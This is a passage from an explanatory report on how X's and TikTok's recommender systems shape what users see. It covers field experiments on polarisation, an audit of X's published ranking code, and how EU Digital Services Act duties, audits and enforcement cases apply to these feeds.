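Twitter's study recorded which tweets people saw but not what they thought of them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 American users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, which PNAS Nexus published in 2025. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and, at the same moment, the ten newest from the accounts they followed. Participants then answered questions about every tweet, in random order.

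The table gives the difference that ranking made, in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers varied within the chronological feed.

| Participants' answers | Effect of ranking |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Political tweet is partisan | +0.24 |
| Political tweet is hostile to the reader's opponents or allies | +0.24 |
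| Reader thinks better of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The last row matters most for the objective. Twitter's tests had shown that people spent more time on the ranked feed, but users said they wanted its political tweets less than those they would have seen in chronological order. A formula that rewards engagement can't account for that difference unless somebody asks users and adds their answers.

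The researchers also wrongly predicted how the ranked feed would affect people's emotions, which bears on how well anyone understands these systems. They expected it to make people happier and less angry, because platforms choose versions that keep users coming back. But readers felt more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions in the survey.

Milli and colleagues then reordered each reader's roughly 20 tweets by what that reader said they wanted. The result was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one avoided most of this problem.

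These are immediate reactions to single tweets, and they may fade. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. The chronological feed is an imperfect baseline, because people follow accounts that earlier ranking showed them, and authors write in the style that ranking promotes.

### Changing one ingredient

Comparing two whole feeds can't show which posts changed how people feel. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, therefore altered only one kind of post. Science published their experiment in 2025. A language model checked each political post in a participant's feed for eight attitudes that earlier research had identified as threats to democracy, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition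 to bipartisan cooperation. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile.

The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, during the American presidential campaign, with 1,256 participants. For the first three days, a browser extension only recorded the feed. For the next seven, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and inserted extra ones for others, while control groups saw their feeds in the usual order. Participants rated the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

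People who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and people who saw more ended 2.5 points colder. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 and from −4.79 to −0.17, so the direction is fairly secure but the size is uncertain. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so it can't show whether the effect lasted. Changes in anger and sadness appeared while people were scrolling but not in the final survey.

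The intervention made no significant difference to how much people used X, and the researchers suggest that a platform could adopt it with little downside. The sample was too small to establish that. People who saw extra hostile posts had a reshare rate of 1.07 per cent, against 0.52 per cent in their control group, and even this doubling was not statistically significant. Companies like YouTube launch changes for gains of less than a tenth of a per cent, which an experiment with about 1,000 people could not detect.

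This experiment shows that the posts changed people's feelings, but not that X's ranking promotes such posts. To show that, researchers would have to know how X scores them. The engagement data are only suggestive. Political posts got more engagement than others, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If X amplifies hostility, it may do so mainly by amplifying politics in general.

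### Switching the ranked feed on and off

The longest experiment ran for about seven weeks in 2023, without X's participation, and was published in *Nature* in February 2026. Gauthier, Hodler and two co-authors recruited 4,965 active American users, according to Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), and randomly assigned each to the ranked or the chronological feed. They paid participants to stay on that feed, surveyed them before and after, and recorded which accounts they followed.

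People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved towards conservative positions. They gave higher priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, were more likely to find the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and held more pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine. Costa, in *Does X’s Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, puts the shifts at roughly 0.1 standard deviations on several measures. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from the middle to a position more conservative than 54 per cent of people. Participants did not become more likely to call themselves Republicans or to dislike the other party.

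Switching in the opposite direction, from ranked to chronological, had no comparable effect. The researchers attribute this to changes in which accounts people followed. They examined more than 260,000 posts and found that ranking promoted conservative activists and demoted traditional news outlets. University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) describes how people who saw the activists began to follow them and kept following them after the ranked feed was off. Their chronological feeds therefore still showed posts from those accounts.

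The experiments at Facebook and Instagram could not rule out that years of ranking had already changed their users' politics. On X, researchers have since seen an effect that appears when ranking starts and persists after it stops.

The follow lists may not fully explain the asymmetry. People had chosen their original feed, so those who switched the ranked feed on differed from those who switched it off. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the philosopher Belén Laspra notes that unobserved traits could influence both the choice of feed and the response to it. Other experts quoted there point out that X has changed since 2023 and that the study covers only active users in one country. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist, thinks the shift may be a by-product of optimising for attention,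 because the most engaging political posts on X at that time were conservative. The experiment can't distinguish this from a deliberate preference for conservative posts, since both would fill the feed with the same posts.

### Reading the 2025 code backwards

X's published code should help with such questions, but it is in two repositories. Twitter released the first, "the-algorithm", in March 2023, and it received substantial updates in July 2023 and September 2025. The second, "x-algorithm", dates from January 2026 and contains a rewritten system, so a finding about one repository may not apply to the other.

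The code X published in 2023 did not include the weights in use. A text file published elsewhere listed some weights, but readers have interpreted it differently. According to NYU CSMaP, a like counted half as much as a retweet and a reply counted 27 times as much as a retweet, which would make a reply count 54 times as much as a like. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, report from the same analysis that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like.

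Bekavac and Mayer audited the first repository as it stood after the 2025 update. Because it has about 615,000 lines spread over dozens of services, they used X's public statements to list the components worth inspecting and started from the code that assembles the finished feed. From there they did what they call a backwards walk, following each signal to the code that produced it. They set aside any code that the running feed could not reach. They used language models from Anthropic to help trace references between files, and checked every claim about the code themselves.

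They sorted the components into four classes by how much the release lets a reader inspect.

| Class | What the release contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I, fully inspectable | The logic and its numbers | The rule that drops posts older than 48 hours |
| II, parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values in use | The factor that lowers the score of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
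| III, interface only | A call to an outside service or model | The labels that X's language model Grok gives each post |
| IV, opaque | Only a name | The table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into the feed |

The paper follows one post through the system to show how the classes mix in practice. The post is a reply by an author who has a paid blue badge and whom the viewer does not follow. A retrieval service finds the reply by merging about 35 sources. Unpublished settings decide which sources run (Class II), and several of the sources are search indexes that are not in the release (Class III). Fixed rules then check that the reply is less than 48 hours old and that the viewer hasn't seen it (Class I). Outside services add the author's badge status, a measure of how well the post matches the viewer's interests and, if they are switched on, Grok's labels (Class III).

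Next, a model called Navi predicts 15 kinds of engagement. The release contains neither the model nor the weights that combine its predictions. Two multipliers then reduce the score, one because the viewer doesn't follow the author and one because the post is a reply. Each is 0.75 by default, which leaves the reply with 0.5625 of its original score (0.75 × 0.75), but X can use different values in production. Four filters, if active, remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. Finally, the software places the remaining posts among adverts and other modules, including a video carousel whose code is missing (Class IV).

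The reader of this code can follow every step the reply goes through but learns almost nothing about whether it will reach the top. Bekavac and Mayer count 13 dead ends, points where running code depends on a model, service, list or value missing from the release. One is the ranking weights, all 30 of which default to 0.0, so the formula as released would give every post a score of zero. The code does set a permitted range for each weight, but for 22 of them the range is −10,000 to 10,000, so the reader can't even tell whether X rewards or penalises the action.

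Other parts are readable but lead nowhere. The formula for an account's reputation, for example, is complete apart from a later adjustment:

reputation = 130 + 5.21 × ln(p)

Here p measures how strongly the network of followers leads to the account. The software rounds the result and keeps it between 0 and 100. An account with a p of one in a million scores 58, and an account with a p ten times as high scores 70. Anyone with the data could calculate an account's reputation, but the score now affects the feed only as an input to the ranking model, so nobody outside X can tell whether a 12-point difference matters.

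### Labels defined inside Grok

Bekavac and Mayer found the largest loss of visibility in the labelling of posts. Grok can attach 13 annotations to a post, including "spam", "low quality" and a score for "slop", a slang term for worthless AI-generated content. The release defines none of these terms. The filters that act on these annotations are easy to read, but they essentially just remove whatever Grok has labelled spam.

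In the 2023 system, classifiers trained for a specific task made such judgements, and the release showed their design but not their learned weights. Publishing Grok's prompts would only partly help auditors, because the same model might label the same post differently a second time. X stores one label per post and bases its decisions on that label, so auditors would also need the stored labels.

Another annotation labels a post's political inclination as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, it is used only for metrics and "does not affect the recommendations". Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. However, if X turns on the relevant logging, the system records how many left-wing, right-wing and neutral posts each viewer received, and services outside the release could use those records. X may therefore have had unpublished data that it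 could use to monitor its feed for a political tilt.

The paid badge's effect on ranking can no longer be read from X's published code. The March 2023 code multiplied the score of a badge holder's post by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else, so anyone could see the advantage and object to it. The 2025 code no longer runs those multipliers, but the ranking model still receives the badge as an input and may have learned to favour badge holders a great deal, slightly or not at all. Outsiders don't know which, but X could find out by scoring matched posts with the badge switched on and off.

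Old code can mislead anyone who reads such a release. The 2025 version still contains files from 2023 that the feed no longer uses, and these files refer to 36 undefined settings. Bekavac and Mayer would have reported these settings as further gaps if they had not checked which code the feed can reach. Their audit is limited to released files, so they can't say which parts X has switched on or how often a filter removes a post. They did not analyse the 2026 repository, which appeared after they had begun.

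### The 2026 design

Elon Musk, X's owner, promised on 10 January 2026 to publish all the code that decides which posts and adverts people see, and to repeat this every four weeks with notes for developers. PPC Land (2026) reported the first release on 20 January. The notes in the May version list a single update, dated 15 May, more than 16 weeks after the first release.

The January code had about 100 files and just under 10,000 lines, according to Paul, in *X open sources Grok-based For You recommendation algorithm under Apache-2.0 license*. The newsletter helloai describes the design as "one transformer model and a handful of pipes around it". The older repository is about 60 times as large, but that ratio exaggerates the simplification because the older repository also holds code for search, follow suggestions and push notifications.

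The new system collects recent posts from followed accounts in a store called Thunder. To find posts from other accounts, it uses a component called Phoenix. One network in Phoenix represents the viewer as a list of numbers, and another does the same for every post. Phoenix then retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the viewer's, much as Google's RankEmbed matches queries with pages.

A second part of Phoenix ranks the posts from both sources. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and X adapted it from the published version of Grok. Its input is the viewer's history of actions, such as likes, replies and shares, together with the candidate posts. The central operation in a transformer is attention, which decides how much each item in the history should count when the network assesses a candidate. In simplified form, the weight on the i-th past action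 is

wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

where q is a list of d numbers computed from the candidate and kᵢ is a list of the same length computed from the past action. Suppose a viewer has liked a post about cycling, replied to one about an election and shared a recipe, and the candidate is about a bicycle race. If the values of q·k/√d are 2, 0 and 0, the cycling post gets 79 per cent of the weight and the other two share the rest. The network uses these weights to mix information from the three actions, repeats the process in further layers and ends with a probability for each action the viewer might take.

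The network learned from users' behaviour to give cycling and bicycle races lists of numbers that match. Nobody had to specify that the two belong together. This is what X means by removing hand-engineered features. Engineers no longer have to define a signal for shared interests or decide how quickly an old like should lose importance.

X claims in its documentation to have removed every such feature and "most heuristics", meaning hand-written rules, but the rules that remain are important. The software removes duplicates, posts that are too old, posts the viewer has already seen or wrote themselves, posts from blocked or muted accounts, and posts containing words the viewer has muted. A weighted sum still turns the predicted probabilities into one score. Separate rules then lower the scores of posts by repeated authors and adjust the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow.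 After the ranking, another filter removes deleted posts, spam and gore. X still retrieves quantities that people defined, such as engagement counts and the number of mutual followers. Its claim is about how the model judges relevance, so these quantities may serve other purposes, such as placing adverts.

The May release added the code that places adverts and a service called Grox, which detects spam, sorts posts into categories and enforces X's rules. It also included a small trained version of Phoenix, so that anyone could run retrieval and ranking from start to finish. *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* points out that the public code contains guesses about the viewer, judgements about posts, and items that the software inserts after ranking, so the feed is more than a list of posts sorted by score. Outsiders still could not reproduce a real feed, because X gave the formula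 for the score without the weights and supplied a "mini" model instead of the one that ranks posts for the public.

### Less code, more learned numbers

In some ways the new design is easier to understand. One person can read 10,000 lines of code in a few days, and the route from request to feed fits on one diagram. The transformer also scores each candidate independently, because a mask stops candidates from attending to one another. An engineer who wants to know why a post ranked high can delete one like from the viewer's history, score the post again and attribute any change to that like. If candidates affected each other's scores, the engineer would also have to reproduce the rest of the batch.

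This test works for single actions but less well for a long history. If a viewer has liked 500 posts about cycling, deleting one like will change almost nothing, even though the 500 together may determine the feed. There are far too many possible groups of likes to try deleting each one.

The attention weights are harder to interpret than their simple formula suggests. The mini model has two layers with four sets of attention weights in each, so a single candidate produces eight sets. The second layer works on information that the first has already mixed, so a high weight there no longer corresponds to one identifiable action. X also stores the numbers for users and posts in shared tables through hashing, which can assign unrelated items to the same row. An engineer trying to interpret a row might therefore find that it represents several things at once.

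The older system had readable intermediate steps, so engineers could check a reputation score or a badge multiplier and repair it separately, as Google's engineers could with a search signal. In the new system, engineers can't trace an error in the model's judgement to one such step, and they usually repair it by changing the training data, retraining the model and testing the result. The new system has fewer parts that can become inconsistent with each other without anyone noticing, and that kind of inconsistency was the main complaint in *Hidden Technical Debt*. But much more of each decision now depends on a single part that engineers can't read.

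The audit's four classes measure disclosure, so they do not capture the loss of human understanding. The mini model was released with its code and learned numbers, so it would belong in Class I, where a reader can reconstruct the behaviour from the release. Anyone can run the model and get the same probabilities, but they still could not explain in words why it predicts that a viewer will reply to one post and ignore another.

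### What X withholds and what X could not explain

X could fill several gaps in the public record. It knows the values that the 2025 release left out, which components are running, how it selects evergreen posts, what instructions it gives Grok, and when each of these changed. Musk said in March 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the first repository received only two substantial updates in the following three years. Outsiders therefore can't match the code to the dates of the experiments, but X's engineers could do so from their own records. European law lets regulators and approved researchers ask for such material, and Bekavac and Mayer offer their list of dead ends as a set of precise requests.

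For other questions, X could supply a measurement but probably not an explanation. It can calculate how much a badge raises a post's score, or how often Grok labels conservative posts as spam compared with liberal ones. If the rates differed, the instructions to Grok might not show why, because the model applies its own learned sense of "spam". X can also show that a post ranked first because of a high predicted chance of a reply, but the reason for that prediction lies in the transformer. Methods for splitting learned signals into named components, like those Google has tried, might help explain these results, but the published documentation doesn't describe any.

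The political effects are the hardest to explain, because they depend on what people post and whom they follow as well as on the software. But the code suggests hypotheses specific enough to test. If conservative activists bought the blue badge more often than newspapers did, the multipliers of 4 and 2 in the March 2023 code would have promoted the activists, which is the pattern Gauthier and his co-authors found that year. They could check part of this if they recorded which accounts had badges, and X could rerun old requests with the multipliers set to 1. The code doesn't show whether the multipliers were still active during the experiment, however. The multipliers also can't explain Twitter's own findings from 2020, before anyone could buy a badge.

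## European Union law: duties to explain, assess and audit

X published its code voluntarily, but the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 requires large platforms to account for their ranking systems. The strictest duties apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching them.

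Some of these duties require a platform to explain how its ranking works, and others require it to assess how the ranking affects people and reduce any harm. A company whose engineers can't explain their model may struggle to meet the duties to explain but still be able to assess and reduce harm.

| Article | Duty | Understanding required | Can a learned or agent-tuned system comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
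| 27 | State the main parameters of the ranking and why some matter more | The objective and, in general terms, results | Yes, if broad categories are enough |
| 34 | Assess risks to society every year and before critical changes | Effects | Partly, because tests miss slow and social effects |
| 35 | Reduce those risks effectively | Effects, before and after a change | Yes, if the platform measures the harm |
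| 37 | Undergo a yearly independent audit | Whatever the audited duty requires | Yes, if the platform keeps good records |
| 38 | Offer a feed without profiling | Almost none | Yes |
| 40 | Explain design and logic to regulators, and give approved researchers data | Potentially all four kinds | Only as far as its own engineers understand it |

### Naming the main parameters

Article 27 requires a platform to set out the "main parameters" of its ranking system in its terms and conditions, in plain language. These parameters must explain why the service suggests certain information to a user, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The platform must name the most significant criteria and give reasons for their relative importance. It need not list every parameter, according to the law firm Freshfields' guide *DSA decoded 10*, and the duty does not apply to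 search engines, so Google can leave its hundred search signals out of its terms and conditions.

The law doesn't define "main", so some platforms have supplied their own definitions. *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) reports that TikTok took the term to mean "broad categories of signals", and Snap took it to mean the primary factors that determine the output. Google (for YouTube) and X did not define it.

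The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* explains that in November 2026 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok's feed gives more weight to how long people watch than to their explicit requests to see less of something. TikTok's definition allows a list of categories that includes both signals without revealing which has more weight, which is what a worried user would most want to know.

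In an invented example, a viewer presses "not interested" on a weight-loss video. The system expects the viewer to watch the next weight-loss video for 40 seconds and a cooking video for 15, and it scores each video as

score = expected seconds − penalty for an unwanted topic

If the penalty is 10, the weight-loss video scores 30 and still beats the cooking video. If the penalty is 30, the weight-loss video scores 10 and loses. The order flips at 25. Both versions have the same two main parameters, "viewing time" and "topics you have rejected", but the button changes the order in only one of them. Article 27 does require information about the parameters' relative importance, so under a strict reading the platform would have to disclose which signal usually prevails.

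A platform could answer that question even for a neural network that nobody can read. Engineers can remove one kind of input, rerun a sample of requests and count how many recommendations change. If removing viewing time replaces six of the top ten videos on average and removing location replaces one, viewing time matters more. The results can be misleading when two inputs carry similar information, because removing either one alone changes little. Also testing with both removed would reveal the overlap.

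Platforms can rank signals by importance more easily than they can explain the ranking. If an automated search chose the weights, the true reason for a given weight may be that it belonged to the combination with the best test results. A platform could still state which metric the search maximised and under what constraints. That would tell users more than a list of signals, but a platform can list "broad categories of signals" without disclosing it.

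### A feed without profiling

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their ranking that does not use profiling. In EU law, profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their interests. A list of videos popular across a whole country would qualify as a version without profiling. Engineers can meet this requirement without understanding their main model, because they only have to give users an alternative to it.

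Regulators can also check compliance from outside the platform. If two accounts follow nobody and request the unprofiled list from the same place at the same time, they should get the same results, even if one has watched only football and the other only politics. If the lists differ, viewing history may still be reaching the model in some form.

The option protects only people who find and use it, and it may come too late for some of them. In the seven-week experiment on X, people who switched off the ranked feed kept seeing posts from activists they had begun to follow because of it. The option also doesn't protect anyone from how ranking affects what other people post.

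### Assessing risks: TikTok's report

The law deals with ranking mainly through Articles 34 and 35. Article 34 requires a platform to assess how its service contributes to risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health or minors, and specifically how the design of its recommender affects those risks. Article 35 requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them. Neither article requires the platform to explain why one video ranked above another.

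TikTok's report for 2025 accurately described the risk of recommending too many similar videos but did not measure it. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) compares the report with the Commission's later findings. TikTok acknowledged that recommendations based on people's past behaviour can narrow what they see, and that watching many similar videos may harm them even if every video is within the rules. It called such material "Concentrated Content". But it rated this risk only as part of a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also covers extended use and social comparison. The category's rating was medium-high before TikTok's countermeasures and medium after them.

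TikTok's main countermeasure is a set of "dispersion models", which avoid showing similar videos on sensitive themes in a row. The report omits how much repetition they allow. As evidence for the lower rating, TikTok cited its removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola objects that dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so removals can't show whether someone still gets several sad videos in a row. TikTok judged its user controls by how many people used them, which doesn't show whether the controls changed what those people saw.

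A more useful test would measure the sequences of videos that users get. TikTok could switch the dispersion models on for one random group of users and off for another, then count how many in each group get at least five videos on a sensitive theme among 20 in a row. If the share were 4 per cent with the models off and 1 per cent with them on, the models would clearly reduce exposure, and nobody would need to examine their inner workings to know this. TikTok would also have to ask users how they felt, because a count of videos doesn't show harm.

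The company would also need to look beyond the average user. Suppose that half the videos shown to one user in 100 concern self-harm or extreme dieting, compared with 1 per cent of the videos shown to everyone else. The average across all users is about 1.5 per cent, which gives little sign that such material fills half of anyone's feed.

Other platforms seem to have the same gaps as TikTok. Liberties and EPD, two European civil-society organisations, reviewed risk reports and found long lists of countermeasures without baseline figures, rates of amplification or comparisons with what would have happened otherwise. They called recommenders the "least assessable structural component of systemic risk". Platforms routinely make such comparisons to find out whether a change will increase viewing, so a lack of skill doesn't explain why similar figures for harm are missing.

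### Can an annual assessment keep up?

Platforms must assess their risks once a year, and again before they deploy a function likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. The law sets no numerical threshold for "critical". *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) found that in the first audits of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, the auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to carry out the extra assessment. The auditors did not decide whether any particular launch should have had one.

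The rule suits occasional launches of large new products, such as the TikTok Lite Rewards programme, which TikTok withdrew from the EU after failing to assess it first. But a ranking system can change a great deal through steps that each look unimportant. Instagram launches more than 500 models a year, and YouTube's agents run about 100 experiments a week. If 100 successive changes each made harmful sequences 0.5 per cent more common, none would seem critical, but together they would make such sequences 65 per cent more common (1.005¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.65).

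On a platform with 45 million users in the EU, a live test on 1 per cent of them reaches 450,000 people. If the platform does the extra assessment only before the full launch, and not before the test, those people may already have experienced the harm the assessment was supposed to prevent.

A platform could deal with gradual change by keeping a small group of users on the version it last assessed. The platform would have to carry out a new assessment whenever the difference between this group and everyone else passed a set limit, however small the latest change was. Twitter kept 1 per cent of its users on its old feed for years, so the method is practical. However, the old version would slowly become a worse comparison as people wrote posts to suit the new one.

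The platform could also assess the tuning program instead of every setting it picks. This works fairly well for a program like LinkedIn's, which searched a known range of weights under written limits, because assessors could test the worst settings it was allowed to choose. It works less well for YouTube's agents, because nobody can list in advance every reward formula they might write. A pre-launch assessment of such a system would have to focus on the limits that ordinary software enforces while the agents run, and on whether anyone measures the relevant harms.

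### What the auditors concluded

Article 37 requires an outside firm to check every year whether the platform has met its duties. Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. According to Albert, for Articles 34 and 35 the auditors mostly checked paperwork to see whether the platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. Most of their conclusions were positive or "positive with comments".

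Auditors refused to give an opinion on these articles for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. An industry group to which the three firms belong had advised auditors that in many cases they should reach no conclusion on a duty the Commission was already investigating because, it said, the Commission might hold evidence the auditor had not seen. Albert thinks the firms also feared legal trouble if the Commission later disagreed with them. He cites the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the law permits such refusals. In practice, the refusals mean that auditors offer no judgement on the platforms that worry regulators most.

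FTI Consulting (2024), which audited X for the year to August 2024, did not follow that advice. It gave the only negative conclusions on risk management in the first round of audits. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) quotes FTI as saying it had not seen evidence of "robust and effective" assessments. FTI found basic gaps in how X had examined its recommender's influence on risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but did not provide it. FTI also could not confirm that X had kept the supporting documents that Article 34 requires.

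X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these articles, arguing that the rules were still uncertain and that the Commission might reach different conclusions from the auditor. That argument has some force, but most of the gaps FTI reported were failures to examine or document something, and X could have fixed those without knowing how the Commission would interpret the rest. For the second round X hired another firm, as the law allows. The new auditor, BDO, a member of the same industry group, gave no conclusion where the Commission was investigating X.

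Auditors also used different methods to test compliance with the duties on recommenders in Articles 27 and 38. YouTube's auditor compared recommendations before and after changing a user's settings, which Chapman considers the most robust approach. Pinterest's auditor examined documentation and code to see whether opting out of profiling affected the main parameters. Facebook's auditor seems to have relied mostly on the company's description of the system and a sample of changes. X's auditor planned substantive tests but lacked the resources to run them. Chapman found little discussion of the data the auditors had used, such as the weights behind the "most significant" criteria.

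Even a thorough audit of this kind would leave the effects of ranking largely unexamined. The stated purpose of BDO's report, published by X (2025), is to judge the company's "systems and processes", and a company with an orderly process for approving new models can still approve one that makes people miserable.

A negative overall opinion also reveals almost nothing about a platform's ranking system, because failing a single duty makes the whole opinion negative. In the second round, 19 platforms received a negative overall opinion and only one, Stripchat, a fully positive one, according to Gjorgjiev (2026). Yet auditors gave negative conclusions on only 6 per cent of individual duties, down from 11 per cent. Google reports that EY found its five services compliant with 331 of 352 audited duties, or 94 per cent. That is about 70 duties per service. If each duty had an independent 94 per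 cent chance of passing, a service would pass all of them only about once in 75 audits.

KPMG, itself one of the auditors, found that content moderation duties, such as handling users' complaints, received the largest number of negative conclusions in the second round of audits, while the Commission's requests for information mainly concerned risk assessment, followed by recommenders. Auditors may have found it easier to fail a company on a complaints procedure with clear requirements than on a risk assessment with no agreed standard.

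### Answering regulators and researchers

Article 40 goes further than Article 27 by letting regulators require a platform to explain the design and logic of its recommender, and by letting approved researchers obtain unpublished data they need to study risks to society. Bekavac and Mayer, who audited X's released code, point out that Article 40 neither mentions source code nor excludes it. They cite a 2025 review of 176 studies of algorithms, which found only one that had inspected source code, and that study did not concern a recommender.

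When agents have tuned a system, the record of experiments may be more useful to a regulator than the code. A regulator could learn from a record like YouTube's Experiment Journal which version won, on which metric and by how much, and could ask whether anyone had checked for harm. But if the only explanation in the record is the guess the agent made before the test, no legal duty can produce a better one.

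Platforms can ask for changes to a researcher's request if granting it would expose trade secrets or other confidential information, and they remove passages from the reports they publish. Chapman notes that TikTok redacted its definition of "directly and easily accessible", the standard its feed controls must meet. It is hard to see how a competitor could exploit that definition, and without it the public can't judge whether TikTok's controls meet its own definition.

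Platforms have a weaker case for keeping information from regulators than from the public. *Regulating high-reach AI* (2024) argues for "vertical" transparency, or disclosure to a platform's supervisors, as the way to understand risks that appear only in aggregate. A regulator could inspect the hidden signal in YouTube's reward formula without publishing it. The public would then have to trust the regulator's judgement, and the regulator would need staff who could tell a good experiment from a bad one.

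### The cases against X

On 5 December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, charging X €120 million two years after opening its investigation (Associated Press, *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros*, PBS, 2025). None of the three breaches concerned ranking. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) explains that the paid blue badge deceived users and exposed them to scams, and that X's archive of adverts was unreliable. The third breach was that researchers could no longer independently access X's public data, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

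Tech Digest's *EU fines X €120 million for violating Digital Services Act* reports that Musk replied "Bullshit" on X. American officials accused Europe of targeting American companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, rejected suggestions that the fine was censorship.

X's breach of its duty to give researchers access to public data reflects badly on the audits. FTI, the one firm willing to criticise X's risk management, had judged X compliant with that duty, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*. FTI had relied on a review of X's internal processes, but researchers who had tried to get the data could have told it that X was not complying.

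A different part of the investigation that began in December 2023 covers X's ranking. On 26 January 2026 the Commission extended that part and opened a new case about Grok (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The extension covers the effects of X's switch to a recommender based on Grok, according to the Commission's text in LatestLY's *Elon Musk's X Faces Fresh EU Probe*. The new case covers Grok's functions on X, including its use to make sexualised images of real people, and whether X submitted a risk assessment before deploying those functions.

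The outcome could show what "critical impact" means in practice. The switch to a Grok-based recommender is about as large as a change to a ranking system can be. If it did not require a new assessment, the small changes that agents make every day would not require one either.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or closely tied to it, so X should not have been free to leave it out. The Grok investigation had no outcome when she wrote on 3 December 2026.

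### TikTok and viewing time

The Commission has examined the workings of a feed most closely in its case against TikTok. In February 2026 it provisionally found that features such as infinite scrolling, autoplay and push notifications made the app addictive. In July it raised concerns about the protection of children on TikTok and told Meta to change the "addictive design" of Facebook and Instagram. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November, concerns the recommender itself. It states that the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind TikTok recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

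The Commission provisionally found that TikTok did not properly assess this risk and that its safeguards don't work well enough. A senior official accepted that the target was TikTok's engagement-based business model, according to an AFP report in Khaleej Times, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that TikTok told Reuters the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted the platform's architecture. TikTok also said that it gives users direct control over what they see. It can examine the Commission's files and respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which may include a fine.

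The Commission could object to the pattern of TikTok's recommendations without knowing why the model picks any particular video. But its suggested remedies do concern how the system works. They include giving more weight to explicit preferences, making controls easier to use, testing the algorithm regularly and no longer using viewing time as a signal.

That last remedy is complicated because viewing time can enter a ranking system in three places. It can be an input, such as a record that someone watched the last dieting video to the end, or something the model predicts and the formula rewards. It can also be the metric that engineers or a tuning program use to choose between versions. If TikTok removed only the input, the model could infer much the same interest from likes, replays and searches. If TikTok also removed viewing time from the formula but still chose whichever version kept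 people watching longest, that selection could gradually bring back similar behaviour in the feed.

TikTok would therefore have to show that harmful sequences had become rarer, whichever signals it had removed. The regular tests the Commission called for could provide that evidence if they count such sequences as well as how often people press a button.

### Regulating effects instead of mechanisms

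Much of the law doesn't depend on an explanation of how these systems work, which is the best reply to the complaint that nobody can explain them. Regulators approve some medicines based on trials before anyone fully understands how the drugs work. Similarly, a platform could show that its feed rarely sends vulnerable people long runs of harmful videos, and keep showing this as the model changes. This approach also suits automated tuning, because a limit on harmful sequences applies equally whether an engineer sets a weight, Bayesian optimisation finds it, or an agent writes a reward term.

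If such a limit were written as an outcome, the company could make it a guardrail in the tuning program, and so use the program to prevent harm as well as to increase viewing. The program would reject a version that broke the limit, just as it rejects one that loses too many job applications or clicks.

The comparison with medicines is weaker in one respect, because a feed, unlike a drug, keeps changing after its trial. A platform would have to test continuously, and an optimiser would learn to satisfy the chosen measure. If five sad videos in every 20 breached the limit, the system might show four. If the limit relied on a classifier to recognise sad videos, the system might show more of those the classifier missed. Regulators would need to vary their tests and check samples by hand.

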